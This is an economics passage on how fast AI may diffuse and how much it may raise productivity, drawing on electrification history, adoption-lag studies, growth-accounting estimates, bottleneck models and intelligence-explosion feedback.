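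The best-known study of slow diffusion is by the economic historian David (1990), who tried to explain why computers had done so little for productivity by looking at the history of electrification. In 1899, only 3% of American homes had electric light, and electric motors made up less than 5% of the capacity for driving factory machinery. Robert Solow had said in 1987 that computers could be seen "everywhere but in the productivity statistics", and David joked that an observer in 1900 might have said the same about dynamos.

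| Year | Electric share of factory drive | Output per hour worked (1899 = 100) | Output per unit of capital (1899 = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1899 | Under 5% | 100 | 100 |
| 1909 | 25% | 114 | 85 |
| 1919 | Just over 50% | 128 | 70 |
| 1929 | 78% | 220 | 107 |

Electrification was well under way by 1909. Horsepower figures in Atack and Bateman's *Power in manufacturing-horsepower of equipment* imply that the electric share had passed 11% by 1904. Yet output per hour grew by little more than 1% a year until 1919, and then by 5.6% a year in the 1920s.

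*From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) explains the delay by describing how factories used their motors. In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned long metal shafts that hung from the ceiling. Belts connected the machines to the shafts, so the machines had to stand in rows beneath them. All the shafts turned all day, even if few machines were in use. The first manufacturers to electrify replaced the steam engine with a large motor and kept the shafts. From the 1890s, many switched to group drive, in which a smaller motor turned a short shaft for each group of machines. Unit drive, which became common later, gave every machine its own motor and eliminated the shafts.

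Saving energy was a minor benefit of electric drive. Group drive typically cut coal use by 20 to 25%, but fuel was at most about 3% of production costs, so this saved less than 1% of the total. Unit drive let manufacturers arrange machines in the order of the work, move materials with overhead cranes and put up lighter buildings. In 1901 Francis Crocker, an engineering professor, summarised reports from factories whose output had risen by 20 to 30% or more with the same floor space, machines and workers.

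Most manufacturers could not get these gains without a new or heavily rebuilt plant, and their old plants still worked. Suppose an existing factory spends 80 cents on wages and materials for each item. A new electric factory would spend only 65 cents, but its building and machines would add 25 cents per item, for a total of 90. The owner of the old factory does better to keep running it, because its construction costs are already sunk. A newcomer would have to spend 20 cents per item on an old-style building, for a total of 100, and so builds the electric factory instead. *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) attributes much of the slow adoption before the 1920s to this problem. A shoe factory in Maine was still using a motor to turn its old line shafts in 1962.

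Electricity also had to get cheaper. Between 1899 and 1909, most factory motors ran on power that the manufacturers generated themselves. Large regional utilities didn't cut their prices substantially until about 1914, and in the 1920s firms invested heavily in new plants. Total factor productivity in manufacturing (output per unit of combined labour and capital) had grown by less than 1% a year for three decades. From 1919 to 1929 it grew by more than 5% a year, and growth accelerated in 13 of the 14 main industry groups.

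David and Wright attribute the productivity gains partly to electric motors and partly to a change in the labour market. Mass immigration from Europe had ended, and after 1920 industrial wages were 50 to 70% higher, relative to prices, than a decade earlier. Employers therefore had more reason to make each hour of work productive. Ford's assembly line also spread in those years. The forty years that electricity took depended partly on these conditions, and the gains might have arrived even later in a decade with low wages and little investment.

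David's comparison with computers proved fairly accurate. American productivity growth roughly doubled in the mid-1990s, partly because of information technology, but the faster growth lasted only about ten years.

### How long technologies take to reach countries

One case isn't enough to tell whether forty years is typical. *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) estimated how long 15 technologies took to reach 166 countries over the past two centuries. On average, a country adopted a technology 45 years after its invention.

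Few records show when a country first used a technology, so the two economists inferred the date from later data. In their model, use grows very fast just after a technology arrives and then more steadily. A country where use is still rising steeply therefore probably adopted the technology later than one where use has flattened. An earlier draft, Comin and Hobijn (2008), dates steam and motor ships from a 1788 patent and estimates that they reached the United States in 1813, Argentina in 1868, Japan in 1901 and Nigeria in 1959.

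The draft's average lag was 47 years, with a median of 35 and a standard deviation of 39, so the average is a poor forecast for any single technology. A technology invented ten years later than another reached countries 4.3 years faster, and this trend was about the same before and after 1950. These estimates are rough. For nearly a third of the 1,278 combinations of country and technology, the method put adoption more than ten years before the invention, and the economists discarded those results.

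In 2026 the World Intellectual Property Organization published an update, *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?* (Fink, Menéndez and Raffo), which covers 31 technologies and 139 countries. The average adoption lag was 41 years. The table shows some of its estimates.

| Technology | Lag counted from | Average lag in years |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 1882 | 49 |
| Cars | 1885 | 39 |
| Solar power | 1954 | 56 |
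| Electric cars | 1973 | 37 |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 |
| Wind power | 1978 | 23 |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 |
| 4G mobile networks | 2009 | 2 |

The digital technologies clearly arrived faster, but the table exaggerates the difference. Fink and colleagues start counting from a laboratory invention for solar power but from the commercial launch for 4G, which leaves out the years of development. They measure 4G by the number of people within range of a network, not by how much anyone uses it. Their data also end in 2023, so they could not have observed a lag of more than 14 years for 4G.

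Fast arrival did not always lead to heavy use. The internet took six years on average to reach a country, but developing countries used it only about 44% as intensively as advanced economies did, after adjustment for income and date of arrival. Both papers measure how long a technology takes to arrive in a country, so an analyst estimating when most firms will use it needs to add the time it takes to spread within the country.

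### Do larger systems take longer?

*Growth Dynamics of Energy Technologies* (Wilson, 2015) found that energy technologies whose installed capacity grew more consistently took longer to grow. On a logistic curve, the time from 10% to 90% of the saturation level is 4.4/*k*, where *k* is the initial growth rate, so it does not depend on the saturation level itself. A technology with *k* = 0.4 takes 11 years whether it ends up large or small, and one with *k* = 0.1 takes 44. If larger systems take longer, they must usually have lower growth rates.

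The energy historian Vaclav Smil estimates that coal took about 60 years, from 1840 to 1900, to go from 5% to half of the world's energy supply. The Canadian province of Ontario took 11 years, ending in 2014, to go from getting a quarter of its electricity from coal to getting none. Ontario's example doesn't prove that energy transitions are now fast, because Ontario closed a few power stations in one place and already had nuclear and hydroelectric plants, whereas coal's rise required mines, railways and steam engines across several continents. Grubler, Wilson and Nemet (2016), in *Apples, oranges, and consistent comparisons of the temporal dynamics of energy transitions*, object to comparisons of this kind.

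The relationship has limited use in forecasting because it requires an estimate of the technology's eventual size, which is often in dispute. The causation may also run the other way, since a technology that keeps finding new markets for a century will end up large. The relationship is still useful for checking whether a forecast's size and speed are consistent. For example, there are few precedents for a technology transforming the whole energy system in ten years.

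Adoption time also includes an early, experimental phase before fast growth, which Bento and Wilson (2016) found lasted 22 years on average for 16 energy technologies. Neither unit size nor initial cost seemed to explain the differences in length, but the phase was shorter for technologies that could directly replace an existing one. An LED bulb fits the old socket, for example, whereas an electric car needs somewhere to charge. Similarly, a chatbot that answers questions can readily replace a search engine, but an AI system that runs a company's purchasing can't readily replace the purchasing department.

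### The productivity J-curve

David's account suggests that a technology may do little for productivity while firms reorganise around it. In *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021), Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson argue that measured productivity can even fall during this period, because official statistics miss much of what firms invest in reorganising.

Suppose a company's 100 employees produce 100 units a year. It then buys a new technology, and ten employees spend a year redesigning procedures and training their colleagues. The other 90 produce 90 units, so measured output per employee falls by 10%. The company has also produced a better way of working, but the statistics count the ten employees' hours and not the result of their work, so they understate productivity.

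The next year all 100 employees return to production, and the new procedures help them make 110 units. Measured productivity jumps by 22%. The statistics now overstate productivity growth, because the company is using an asset that took ten people a year to build and nobody counts it as an input. Plotted over time, measured productivity dips and then rises above its starting point, roughly like a letter J. When Brynjolfsson and his co-authors corrected American figures for unmeasured investment connected with computer hardware and software, total factor productivity in 2017 was about 16% higher than the official level.

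A failed technology looks the same at first. If the ten employees' new procedures had been useless, measured productivity would also have fallen by 10% in the first year. Early on, missing gains are therefore weak evidence either way, and anyone who cites the J-curve to explain them needs to say what would count against the technology. Suppose the chance of seeing no gains after five years is 90% for a technology that will eventually succeed and 100% for one that won't. An analyst who began with even odds would lower the probability of success only from 50% to 47%. If only 30% of successful technologies would still show no gains after twenty years, seeing none by then would lower it from 50% to 23%.

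Data from individual firms can distinguish a delayed success from a failure sooner than national figures can. If the technology is a delayed success, firms that adopted it early and reorganised should outperform similar firms that merely bought it, and their gains should increase with the time since adoption. If it is a failure, even firms that reorganised will see no gains, and many will abandon their projects. The factory reports that Crocker collected in 1901 were evidence of a delayed success, almost twenty years before the national figures improved. But they probably left out the failures, so a fair comparison must include firms that adopted the technology and later gave it up.

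### How much do people use AI?

Surveys of AI use produce very different results depending on what they count. The economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming have repeatedly surveyed American adults, the US Census Bureau asks firms whether they use AI to produce goods or services, and OpenAI has published figures for ChatGPT. The figures below run only to 2025, so the growth rates are more informative than the levels.

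| Measure | Earlier figure | Later figure |
|---|---|---|
| US adults aged 18 to 64 who use generative AI | 45% (August 2024) | 55% (August 2025) |
| US working hours in which people use it | 4.1% (November 2024) | 5.7% (August 2025) |
| US firms that use AI to produce goods or services | Under 4% (autumn 2023) | About 10% (autumn 2025) |
| Weekly users of ChatGPT | 200 million (August 2024) | 800 million (October 2025) |
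| Messages sent to ChatGPT each day | 0.45 billion (June 2024) | 2.6 billion (June 2025) |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue | $6 billion (end of 2024) | Over $20 billion (end of 2025) |

More than half of adults used generative AI in August 2025, but they used it in less than 6% of working hours. Adoption estimates also depend on how the survey question is worded. The share of firms reporting AI use rose to about 17% when the Census Bureau began asking about AI in any business function.

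Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, argue that people who describe AI's spread as unprecedented are confusing deployment with diffusion. A company can offer a new model to hundreds of millions of people overnight, but diffusion depends on how many use it, for how long and for what. Almost a year after ChatGPT first offered reasoning models, fewer than 1% of users chose one on a given day. Most American doctors said they used AI, but this included transcribing dictated notes. Only about 12% used it to help with diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. Narayanan and Kapoor also dismiss a popular chart showing that ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months, because the chart stops before the harder part of diffusion begins. A year later, ChatGPT had apparently reached only 200 million.

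They are right about the chart, but some of their other evidence has not held up. ChatGPT's growth picked up again, from 200 million weekly users to 800 million in little more than a year. The figure of under 1% applied to people with free accounts, while 7% of subscribers to the standard paid plan were using reasoning models each day, according to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Within days of GPT-5 beginning to choose the model automatically in August 2025, those shares rose to 7% of free users and 24% of subscribers. Much of the delay had come from a confusing menu, which the company could fix much faster than people change their habits.

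People are also using the technology more intensively. Messages to ChatGPT grew nearly sixfold in a year, faster than the number of users. Revenue more than tripled, which is hard to explain by curiosity alone, although some of the money came from start-ups spending investors' funds.

Hours of use are probably the closest measure of diffusion at work. They rose by 39% in nine months, or about 55% a year. At that rate AI would go from 5.7% to 25% of working hours in a little under three and a half years, whereas electric motors took ten years to go from just under 5% to 25% of factory drive. This projection relies on only two surveys, and an hour in which someone asks a chatbot one question counts the same as an hour of constant use. Motors also hadn't done much for productivity when they reached 25%. On this evidence people are adopting AI considerably faster than manufacturers adopted electric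 motors, but Narayanan and Kapoor are right that the slower work of reorganisation hardly shows in such figures yet.

### Can AI escape the historical lags?

Most people who wanted the internet in the 1990s first had to buy a computer and then wait for faster connections. People can use AI on devices and networks they already have. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that this removes a bottleneck, but think it has made diffusion only slightly faster. They think AI's spread *feels* much faster because people hear about each new use at once and must immediately decide whether to adopt it.

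"Slightly" may be too low for work done entirely on computers. Old factories were expensive to replace, but a new company can design its procedures around AI without constructing a building. If customers can easily switch to such companies, the technology can spread before established firms reorganise. This is more likely in translation or software than in hospitals or airlines, where newcomers need licences and expensive equipment.

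AI might also speed up its own installation. Connecting a new system to a firm's old databases often takes months of programming, and current models can do much of that work. They can also convert records and teach employees to use the system. In 2025 OpenAI was still sending its own engineers to help customers such as the tractor maker John Deere, so installation then took enough work to need human specialists, but better models should shorten the process.

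More capable AI systems will do less to shorten delays that arise outside the technology. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of air traffic control, which still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology although the costs are obvious and better software has been available for decades. They expect such limits to hold even if AI systems learn to improve their own design, though they concede that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if that happens. A very capable system could help write a safety case or draft a regulation, but legislators, unions and insurers would still have to agree to it. The historical lags are therefore a better guide to regulated and physical industries than to software, and a single adoption date for the whole economy would hide that difference.

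### Making a speed estimate

An analyst can estimate the speed of adoption by listing the bottlenecks, estimating how long each will last, and working out which must wait for others. Project managers call the longest chain of dependent tasks the critical path. For example, an analyst might want to know how long it will be before half the hospitals in a country use an AI system that reads chest X-rays without a radiologist checking every image. The durations below are illustrative.

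| Bottleneck | Can start | Central estimate in years | Range in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connecting to hospital records | Now | 1 | 0.5–2 |
| Rules on who is liable for errors | Now | 3 | 1–6 |
| Clinical trials | Now | 2 | 1–3 |
| Regulatory approval | After trials | 1 | 0.5–2 |
| Agreement on payment by insurers | After approval | 2 | 1–4 |
| Spread to half of hospitals | After all the others | 5 | 3–8 |

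Trials, approval and payment must happen in order and take five years together. The liability rules and the connection to records can proceed alongside them and finish sooner, so they add no time. Spreading to half of hospitals takes another five years, for a total of ten. Adding up every row would give 14 years, and counting only the slowest would give five.

The list also shows where better technology would help. If AI cut the time needed to connect to records from a year to a month, the estimate would still be ten years. If it helped hospitals reorganise and halved the time the system took to spread, the estimate would fall to seven and a half years. A dispute over liability would lengthen the estimate only if it lasted more than five years, because the payment agreement should take that long anyway.

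The total would be 5.5 years if every step took the shortest time in its range, and 17 years if every step took the longest. Both extremes are unlikely unless the delays share a cause, such as a scandal that makes regulators, insurers and hospitals cautious at the same time. The analyst should then check the result against the outside view. If past medical imaging systems took 15 years to reach half of hospitals, an estimate of 10 years needs a specific reason, such as a step that this system can skip.

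## Estimating the size of the economic effect

A technology can reach every firm in a country and still add little to output. If half of the country's hospitals use AI to read chest X-rays, the gain depends on how much they were spending on reading them and how much of that they save. Many estimates of AI's effect on growth extend this calculation to every kind of work.

### Share times saving

The calculation rests on a theorem that the economist Charles Hulten published in 1978. When an activity gets cheaper, the productivity of the whole economy rises by that activity's share of the economy multiplied by the proportional cost saving. If a country spends 2% of its national income on bookkeeping and new software cuts the cost by 30%, total factor productivity rises by 2% × 30% = 0.6%. The country gets the same bookkeeping as before and can use the freed workers and offices for something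 else.

This is a one-off rise in the level of productivity. If firms adopt the software over ten years, productivity growth is about 0.06 percentage points a year higher during those years and then returns to its old rate. *Generative AI at the Crossroads* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025) gives the light bulb as an example of a labour-saving invention with this kind of effect.

Hulten's theorem is an approximation for small changes in an economy whose markets work reasonably well. It leaves out new products and faster research, and it fails when a large share of all work becomes nearly free.

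### Two calculations for AI

The economist Daron Acemoglu applied the theorem to AI in 2024, using four inputs. A study of language models suggested that they could affect tasks worth 19.9% of GDP. Another study, of computer vision, found that using AI would pay for only 23% of the tasks it could do. Two experiments, with office professionals and customer-service staff, gave an average saving of 27% in labour costs. Labour made up 57% of the cost of the affected tasks. Multiplying the four gives

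*0.199 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.57 = 0.007*

or 0.7% over ten years, which is 0.07 points a year. People easily misread this result, and Marginal Revolution's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) stresses that it is the total for the decade. Acemoglu thought even this too high, because the experiments covered tasks that are easy to learn and easy to check. Allowing for harder tasks brought the total below 0.55%.

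Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, kept the formula and changed three of the inputs.

| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Their range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the economy's tasks that AI can affect | 19.9% | 60% | 18.5–68% |
| Share of those tasks where using AI pays | 23% | 50% | 23–80% |
| Labour cost saved | 27% | 40% | 27–40% |
| Labour's share of the cost | 57% | 57% | 57% |
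| Productivity gain over ten years | 0.7% | 6.8% | 0.7–12.4% |
| Gain per year, in points | 0.07 | 0.68 | 0.07–1.24 |

The 60% comes from a study that looked at the abilities each job requires instead of its separate tasks. That figure is a share of tasks rather than of GDP, and Aghion and Bunel assume that the two are similar. The earlier estimate that AI would save money on 23% of the tasks used the computing prices of the time. Their 50% assumes that computing costs fall by 22% a year, in which case AI will save money on about half of the tasks within ten years. For the cost saving, they added an experiment in which programmers finished a task 56% faster. Acemoglu had left it out because the task was too narrowly defined.

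Cheaper computing is the best supported of these changes, since nobody expected prices to stay the same for a decade. The figure for exposure is more doubtful, because a job may use abilities that AI has even if AI can't do much of the work. But Acemoglu's lower figure is for the language models of 2023, and models can now complete software tasks that take people more than a day.

Aghion and Bunel also estimated 0.8 to 1.3 points a year by assuming that AI would match earlier waves of technology. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) gives Aghion and Bunel's range as 0.5 to 1.3 points, which neither of the two methods produced.

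Later estimates still differ. Karger and colleagues report a 2025 estimate from the Penn Wharton Budget Model that productivity and GDP would gain 1.5% by 2035, or about 0.15 points a year. The OECD's 2025 estimate was 0.4 to 1.3 points a year for countries with many exposed jobs. The OECD's figure is for labour productivity, which usually rises by more than total factor productivity because it includes the effect of extra equipment.

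In 2025, Anthropic used a sample of conversations with its model Claude to estimate that AI would add 1.8 percentage points to annual labour productivity growth. *AI Economics* (2026) puts this estimate and Acemoglu's into the same formula and finds that the whole gap comes from their different figures for the time saved per task. Acemoglu relied on experiments, while Anthropic asked Claude to judge how long each task would have taken without it, and got savings of around 80%. That method misses the time people spend checking and correcting the answer after the conversation ends, so 80% is probably too high.

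### What steam, electricity and computers contributed

Past technologies provide a comparison for these numbers. The economic historian Nicholas Crafts estimated that steam's contribution to British productivity growth peaked at about 0.4 percentage points a year between 1850 and 1870, some eighty years after James Watt's patent. Aghion and Bunel compare productivity growth before and during two later waves of technology. In Europe, it rose from 1.8% a year before the First World War to 3.1% between 1921 and 1932, as electricity spread through industry. In the United States, it rose from 1.4% to 2.2% between 1996 and 2007, as computers and the internet spread, and then fell to 1%.

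The comparison overstates the effects of electricity and computers, because it includes the effects of everything else that changed between the periods. It still suggests that a technology can transform an economy, as electricity did, by adding roughly one percentage point to annual growth for about a decade. Acemoglu's estimate for AI is about a sixth of steam's peak contribution, and Aghion and Bunel's central estimate is close to the contribution of computers.

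None of these technologies raised the long-run growth rate of the United States, where income per person has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), a summary of an article by the economist Charles Jones, suggests that the country may have needed all those inventions just to keep growing at 2%. If so, a forecast that AI will contribute one percentage point a year is compatible with growth staying at 2%, because AI may only replace the fading contribution of older technologies.

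### Bottlenecks

A desktop computer today has about 100 million times the power of the best machines of the early 1970s, but its owner is nowhere near 100 million times as productive. As computing got cheaper, other parts of the job came to limit how much a person could produce.

Suppose a product takes 100 hours of work, of which AI can do 80 and people must always do the other 20. If AI's part uses no resources and everyone moves to the remaining work, the same 100 hours of labour yield five products instead of one. Output can't exceed five times its original level, however good AI becomes at its part. In general, if people must still do a fraction *f* of the work, the limit is 1/*f* times the original output. In this example, if AI's part still uses a tenth of the original resources, each product takes the equivalent of 8 + 20 = 28 hours of labour, and output rises to about 3.6 times its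 original level.

Multiplying the share by the saving would have given a gain of only 80% here, so Hulten's shortcut doesn't work for changes this large. It works well for activities that make up a small share of the economy. For example, software is about 2% of the US economy, and Jones calculates that an unlimited free supply of it would make the country about 2% richer.

The fivefold gain also requires all the displaced workers to move into the remaining work. In another of Jones's illustrations, AI replaces all cognitive labour, which makes up half of the economy's inputs, and GDP rises by only 19%. If everyone displaced could do the remaining work equally well, output would at least double. A gain as low as 19% is therefore possible only if most of them can't. That is plausible for a few years, since accountants can't quickly become electricians, but less so over several decades.

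Fixed proportions are an extreme assumption too. People can often use more of what has become cheap and less of what has stayed expensive, as when a firm runs extra computer simulations to avoid building a prototype. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, *σ*, which is 0 for fixed proportions and rises as swapping gets easier. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, derive a limit for values of *σ* between 0 and 1, which can be written as

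*(1/f)^(1/(1 − σ))*

The table shows how many times output can rise when the automated tasks cost nothing and all other resources move to the rest.

| Work that still needs people | *σ* = 0 | *σ* = 1/3 | *σ* = 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 2.8 | 4 |
| 20% | 5 | 11 | 25 |
| 10% | 10 | 32 | 100 |

Erdil and Besiroglu cite estimates of 0.45 to 0.87 for *σ*, which would allow enormous gains. But those estimates measure how easily firms can substitute machines for workers, and substituting one task for another may be harder. The formula also assumes an unlimited supply of AI work, whereas Erdil and Besiroglu calculated that all the world's computing hardware in 2023 could run at most 100 million simulated workers.

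The speed at which AI takes over tasks matters as much as how many it eventually takes over. In *Past Automation and Future A.I*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) estimate that the productivity of American machines has grown at least five percentage points a year faster than that of workers. In their account, most past growth came from moving tasks from slowly improving people to quickly improving machines. When they simulate future automation of both production and research, growth speeds up for at least 75 years. But because the tasks people still do hold back overall output, it is only 4% higher by 2040, and 19% higher by 2060, than it would have been at a constant growth rate.

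These numbers are preliminary. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to estimate how many tasks each industry had automated, which they call "heroic measurement" in their March revision. In their scenario where all machines improve as fast as computers have, growth reaches 13% a year by 2040. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) expects at least 30% a year by then, mainly because it expects automation to come sooner. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, argues that growth will accelerate only once AI has taken over the vast majority of weak links.

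### When a technology speeds up research

Hulten's theorem also leaves out what happens when a technology helps people invent things, including better versions of itself. Let *A* be the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much useful work a given set of chips can do, and let *R* be research effort. A standard model of research says that

*growth rate of A = c × R^λ / A^φ*

Here *c* is a constant, *λ* measures how much extra effort helps, and *φ* measures how much harder it gets to find ideas as the easy ones run out. If AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips, doubling *A* doubles the number of AI researchers, so *R* rises in proportion to *A*. Substituting *A* for *R* makes the growth rate proportional to *A^(λ − φ)*. The growth rate therefore rises over time if *λ* is greater than *φ*, that is, if *r* = *λ*/*φ* is greater than 1.

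The ratio *r* is the number of times efficiency eventually doubles when research effort doubles once. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) explains that the threshold is 1 because, above it, each doubling of effort raises efficiency by more than is needed to double effort again. It also argues that efficiency gains are essential. If models became smarter without needing less compute to run, the number of AI researchers would stay fixed, and a fixed number couldn't sustain exponential progress.

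For the US economy as a whole, Erdil and Besiroglu take *r* to be about 0.32, so doubling research effort raises productivity by only about 25%. It may be higher in AI research. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) cites a study by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill that put *r* between 1.2 and 1.9 in three areas of AI research. If *r* stayed in that range after full automation and nothing else slowed the research, AI progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half. The data behind these estimates are limited, and *r* could fall as researchers use up the easier ideas.

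Growth in the whole economy can accelerate with a much lower *r*, because extra output also pays for more machines. If output is *A·K^β*, where *K* is everything that investment can increase, the condition becomes

*λ/φ + β > 1*

Doubling *K* raises output directly by a factor of 2^β. It also doubles the resources available for research, which eventually raises *A* by a factor of 2^(λ/φ). If the two exponents add up to more than 1, doubling *K* eventually more than doubles output, and each doubling happens faster than the last.

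Today *K* is mostly buildings and equipment, and *β* is about 0.4. The sum is then 0.72, so growth doesn't accelerate. If AI could do everything that workers do, investment could increase the supply of labour too. *β* would then approach 1, and any value above 0.68 would be enough for growth to accelerate.

The two routes to faster growth can reinforce each other. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) combined them in a simulation. With software research fully automated, automating just 5% of the work in other sectors was enough to send growth to infinity within six years. No real economy can do that, but the result suggests that the condition was comfortably met. A review by the economists Trammell and Korinek finds that automating all production would sharply raise growth by itself, whereas automating research alone might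 not.

### Could growth become explosive?

Erdil and Besiroglu define explosive growth as world output rising more than 30% above its previous peak in a year, roughly ten times the usual rate. They think the odds of widespread automation followed by such growth this century are about even. Besides the feedback from research, they give two arguments that would hold even if ideas became very hard to find.

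One argument for explosive growth is that investment could increase the number of AI workers very quickly. It assumes that hardware able to match a human brain costs about $15,000 per AI worker. At that price, an economy that invested a fifth of its output would grow by more than 30% a year without any new technology. If the brain does ten times as much computing as assumed, each AI worker would cost $150,000, and the economy would have to invest everything it produced to grow that fast. Estimates of the brain's computing differ by more than a factor of ten, so the argument shows that explosive growth is possible but not that it is likely. Falling hardware prices strengthen the argument over time.

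Finally, they argue that a large enough one-off gain would look explosive while it lasted. A hundredfold rise in output, as in the bottom right corner of the table above, means growth of 58% a year if it takes ten years and about 6% a year if it takes eighty.

The obvious objection is that the world would run short of physical inputs. Erdil and Besiroglu reply that the Earth receives about a thousand times as much energy from the sun as people use, and that towns and cities cover less than 2% of habitable land. They conclude that output could grow about a hundredfold before either ran out. This argument addresses how large the economy could become better than how fast it could grow. At 30% a year, output doubles every 2.6 years, while new American solar farms have recently waited nearly five years for a grid connection. China's economy has grown about 10% a year for long periods and 15% at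 its fastest. Robots might build power lines much faster than people do, but the forecast would then depend on robots as well as software.

Diminishing returns to ideas would matter most if they were steeper than in the past and land or energy also kept *β* below 0.68. Erdil and Besiroglu think it very unlikely that the growing difficulty of research would prevent explosive growth on its own, because investment in AI workers could produce such growth anyway.

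They also think regulation is unlikely to prevent it. Britain banned the export of machinery and the emigration of skilled workers during the Industrial Revolution, but smugglers evaded both bans. A country that held back AI would give up a great deal of income and perhaps military strength. But governments can slow growth without banning anything. A rule that a person must approve every diagnosis or loan keeps people doing that work, which increases *f*. Local opposition can slow growth too. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that it led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

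Even odds for the century seem defensible, but they come from weighing these arguments, not from measurement. No one has tested the growth models behind them on an economy in which machines could do all the work.

### What the evidence from 2026 measures

Evidence about AI's effect on output tests all the inputs to an estimate together, including adoption. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine-tenths of whom said that AI had not affected productivity or employment at their firms over the past three years. On average, they expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years. That is nearly 0.5 percentage points a year, much closer to Aghion and Bunel's estimate than to Acemoglu's. As with electric motors, the lack of gains so far is weak evidence against a large eventual effect. Executives also have little experience of such gains, so their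 expectations are weak evidence that the effect will be large.

Experiments on particular tasks help estimate only the cost saving. Imas separates these experiments from economy-wide data in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?* and adds that coding agents such as Claude Code are too recent to show up in the numbers. Acemoglu used even older experiments, as did Aghion and Bunel.

Anthropic estimated in September 2026, from ratings by its own models, that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. This estimate is relevant to *f*, the share of research that still depends on people. If people would otherwise have done that 26%, and it had become free, research could go 1/0.74, or about 1.35, times as fast under the bottleneck formula with fixed proportions.

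Researchers report much larger gains. In a METR survey, technical workers said AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, and Anthropic's staff put the figure at about 4. Cunningham and colleagues think 4 is very likely an overestimate. People also tend to report how much faster they do the tasks they give to AI, and much of AI research is waiting for experiments. In 2024, OpenAI used about 90% of its research computing for experiments and other work outside the final training of its models.

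To find out whether AI research already sustains its own acceleration, Cunningham and colleagues multiply three numbers. The first, *r*, is how much algorithmic efficiency rises with research effort. They take it to be about 1 because both had been roughly tripling each year. The second is how much AI capability rises with efficiency, about 6.5 points on Epoch AI's general index for each 2.7-fold gain. The third, and least certain, is how much each extra point on the index adds to research effort. The acceleration sustains itself if the product exceeds 1, which requires each point to add more than about 15% (1/6.5) to research effort.

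Claude Opus 4.8 scored 16 points more than the model Anthropic released in February 2025, when AI's benefit to programmers was not clearly above zero. If research became four times as productive over those 16 points, each point raised productivity by about 9% (1.09^16 ≈ 4). On this evidence, AI research had not passed the threshold.

The conclusion is sensitive to *r*. At 1.9, the top of Ho and Whitfill's range, each point would need to add only 8%, and the same evidence would put AI research just over the threshold. The 9% is also an average over a period when AI became much more useful, so the latest points probably add more than the early ones did. But OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research computing used to run coding models had grown a hundredfold in six months. If total research effort is now growing faster than efficiency, *r* is lower than it appears.

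An acceleration in AI research might also do little for the rest of the economy at first. Cunningham and colleagues think an acceleration is more likely in tasks whose results a computer can check, such as software and mathematics. AI could then improve very quickly at designing algorithms while gains in hospitals and on building sites remained modest.

### Which inputs account for the gap

The first three rows of the table start from Acemoglu's calculation and change one input at a time. The other rows vary the assumptions about bottlenecks and research.

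| Input | Change | Effect on the result |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks AI can affect | 20% to 60% | 0.07 to 0.21 points a year |
| Tasks where using AI pays | 23% to 50% | 0.07 to 0.15 points a year |
| Labour cost saved | 27% to 40% | 0.07 to 0.10 points a year |
| Work that still needs people (*σ* = 0) | 50% to 10% | Output limit rises from 2 to 10 times today's |
| Ease of swapping tasks (10% still needs people) | *σ* = 0 to *σ* = 1/2 | Output limit rises from 10 to 100 times today's |
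| Return to AI research, *r* | 1 to 1.9 | Gain needed from each index point falls from 15% to 8% |

Aghion and Bunel's estimate is nearly ten times Acemoglu's. They assume that AI can affect three times the share of tasks and that using it is profitable in about twice the share of those, which together explain a factor of more than six. Their larger cost saving explains the remaining factor of 1.5. The gap between either estimate and explosive growth is much wider, and it depends mostly on how much work will still need people and how soon the rest can be done without them. Raising the share of tasks that AI can affect from 60% to 70% would lift Aghion and Bunel's figure only from 0.68 to 0.80 percentage points a year. Cutting the share of work that still needs people from 20% to 10% would at least double the limit on output.

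## Using expert forecasts

Nobody can yet measure how much work will still need people in 2040, so analysts often ask experts to estimate it. A result such as "even odds by 2047" depends both on the experts' opinions and on how the researchers worded the question, combined the answers and described the result. These choices can move the date by decades.

### Every task by 2047, every job by 2116

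In October 2023, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had recently published in leading AI venues (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2025). Some estimated when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Others estimated when machines could do every *occupation* better and more cheaply, which the survey called full automation of labour. Both definitions concerned what would be feasible rather than what people would adopt, and excluded work where being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury.

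The survey's combined answers gave a 50% chance of machines doing every task by 2047 and every occupation by 2116. Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that beat people at every task could already do every occupation. The date for occupations should therefore be no later than the date for tasks, but it was more than sixty years later in this survey and in similar ones in 2016 and 2022.

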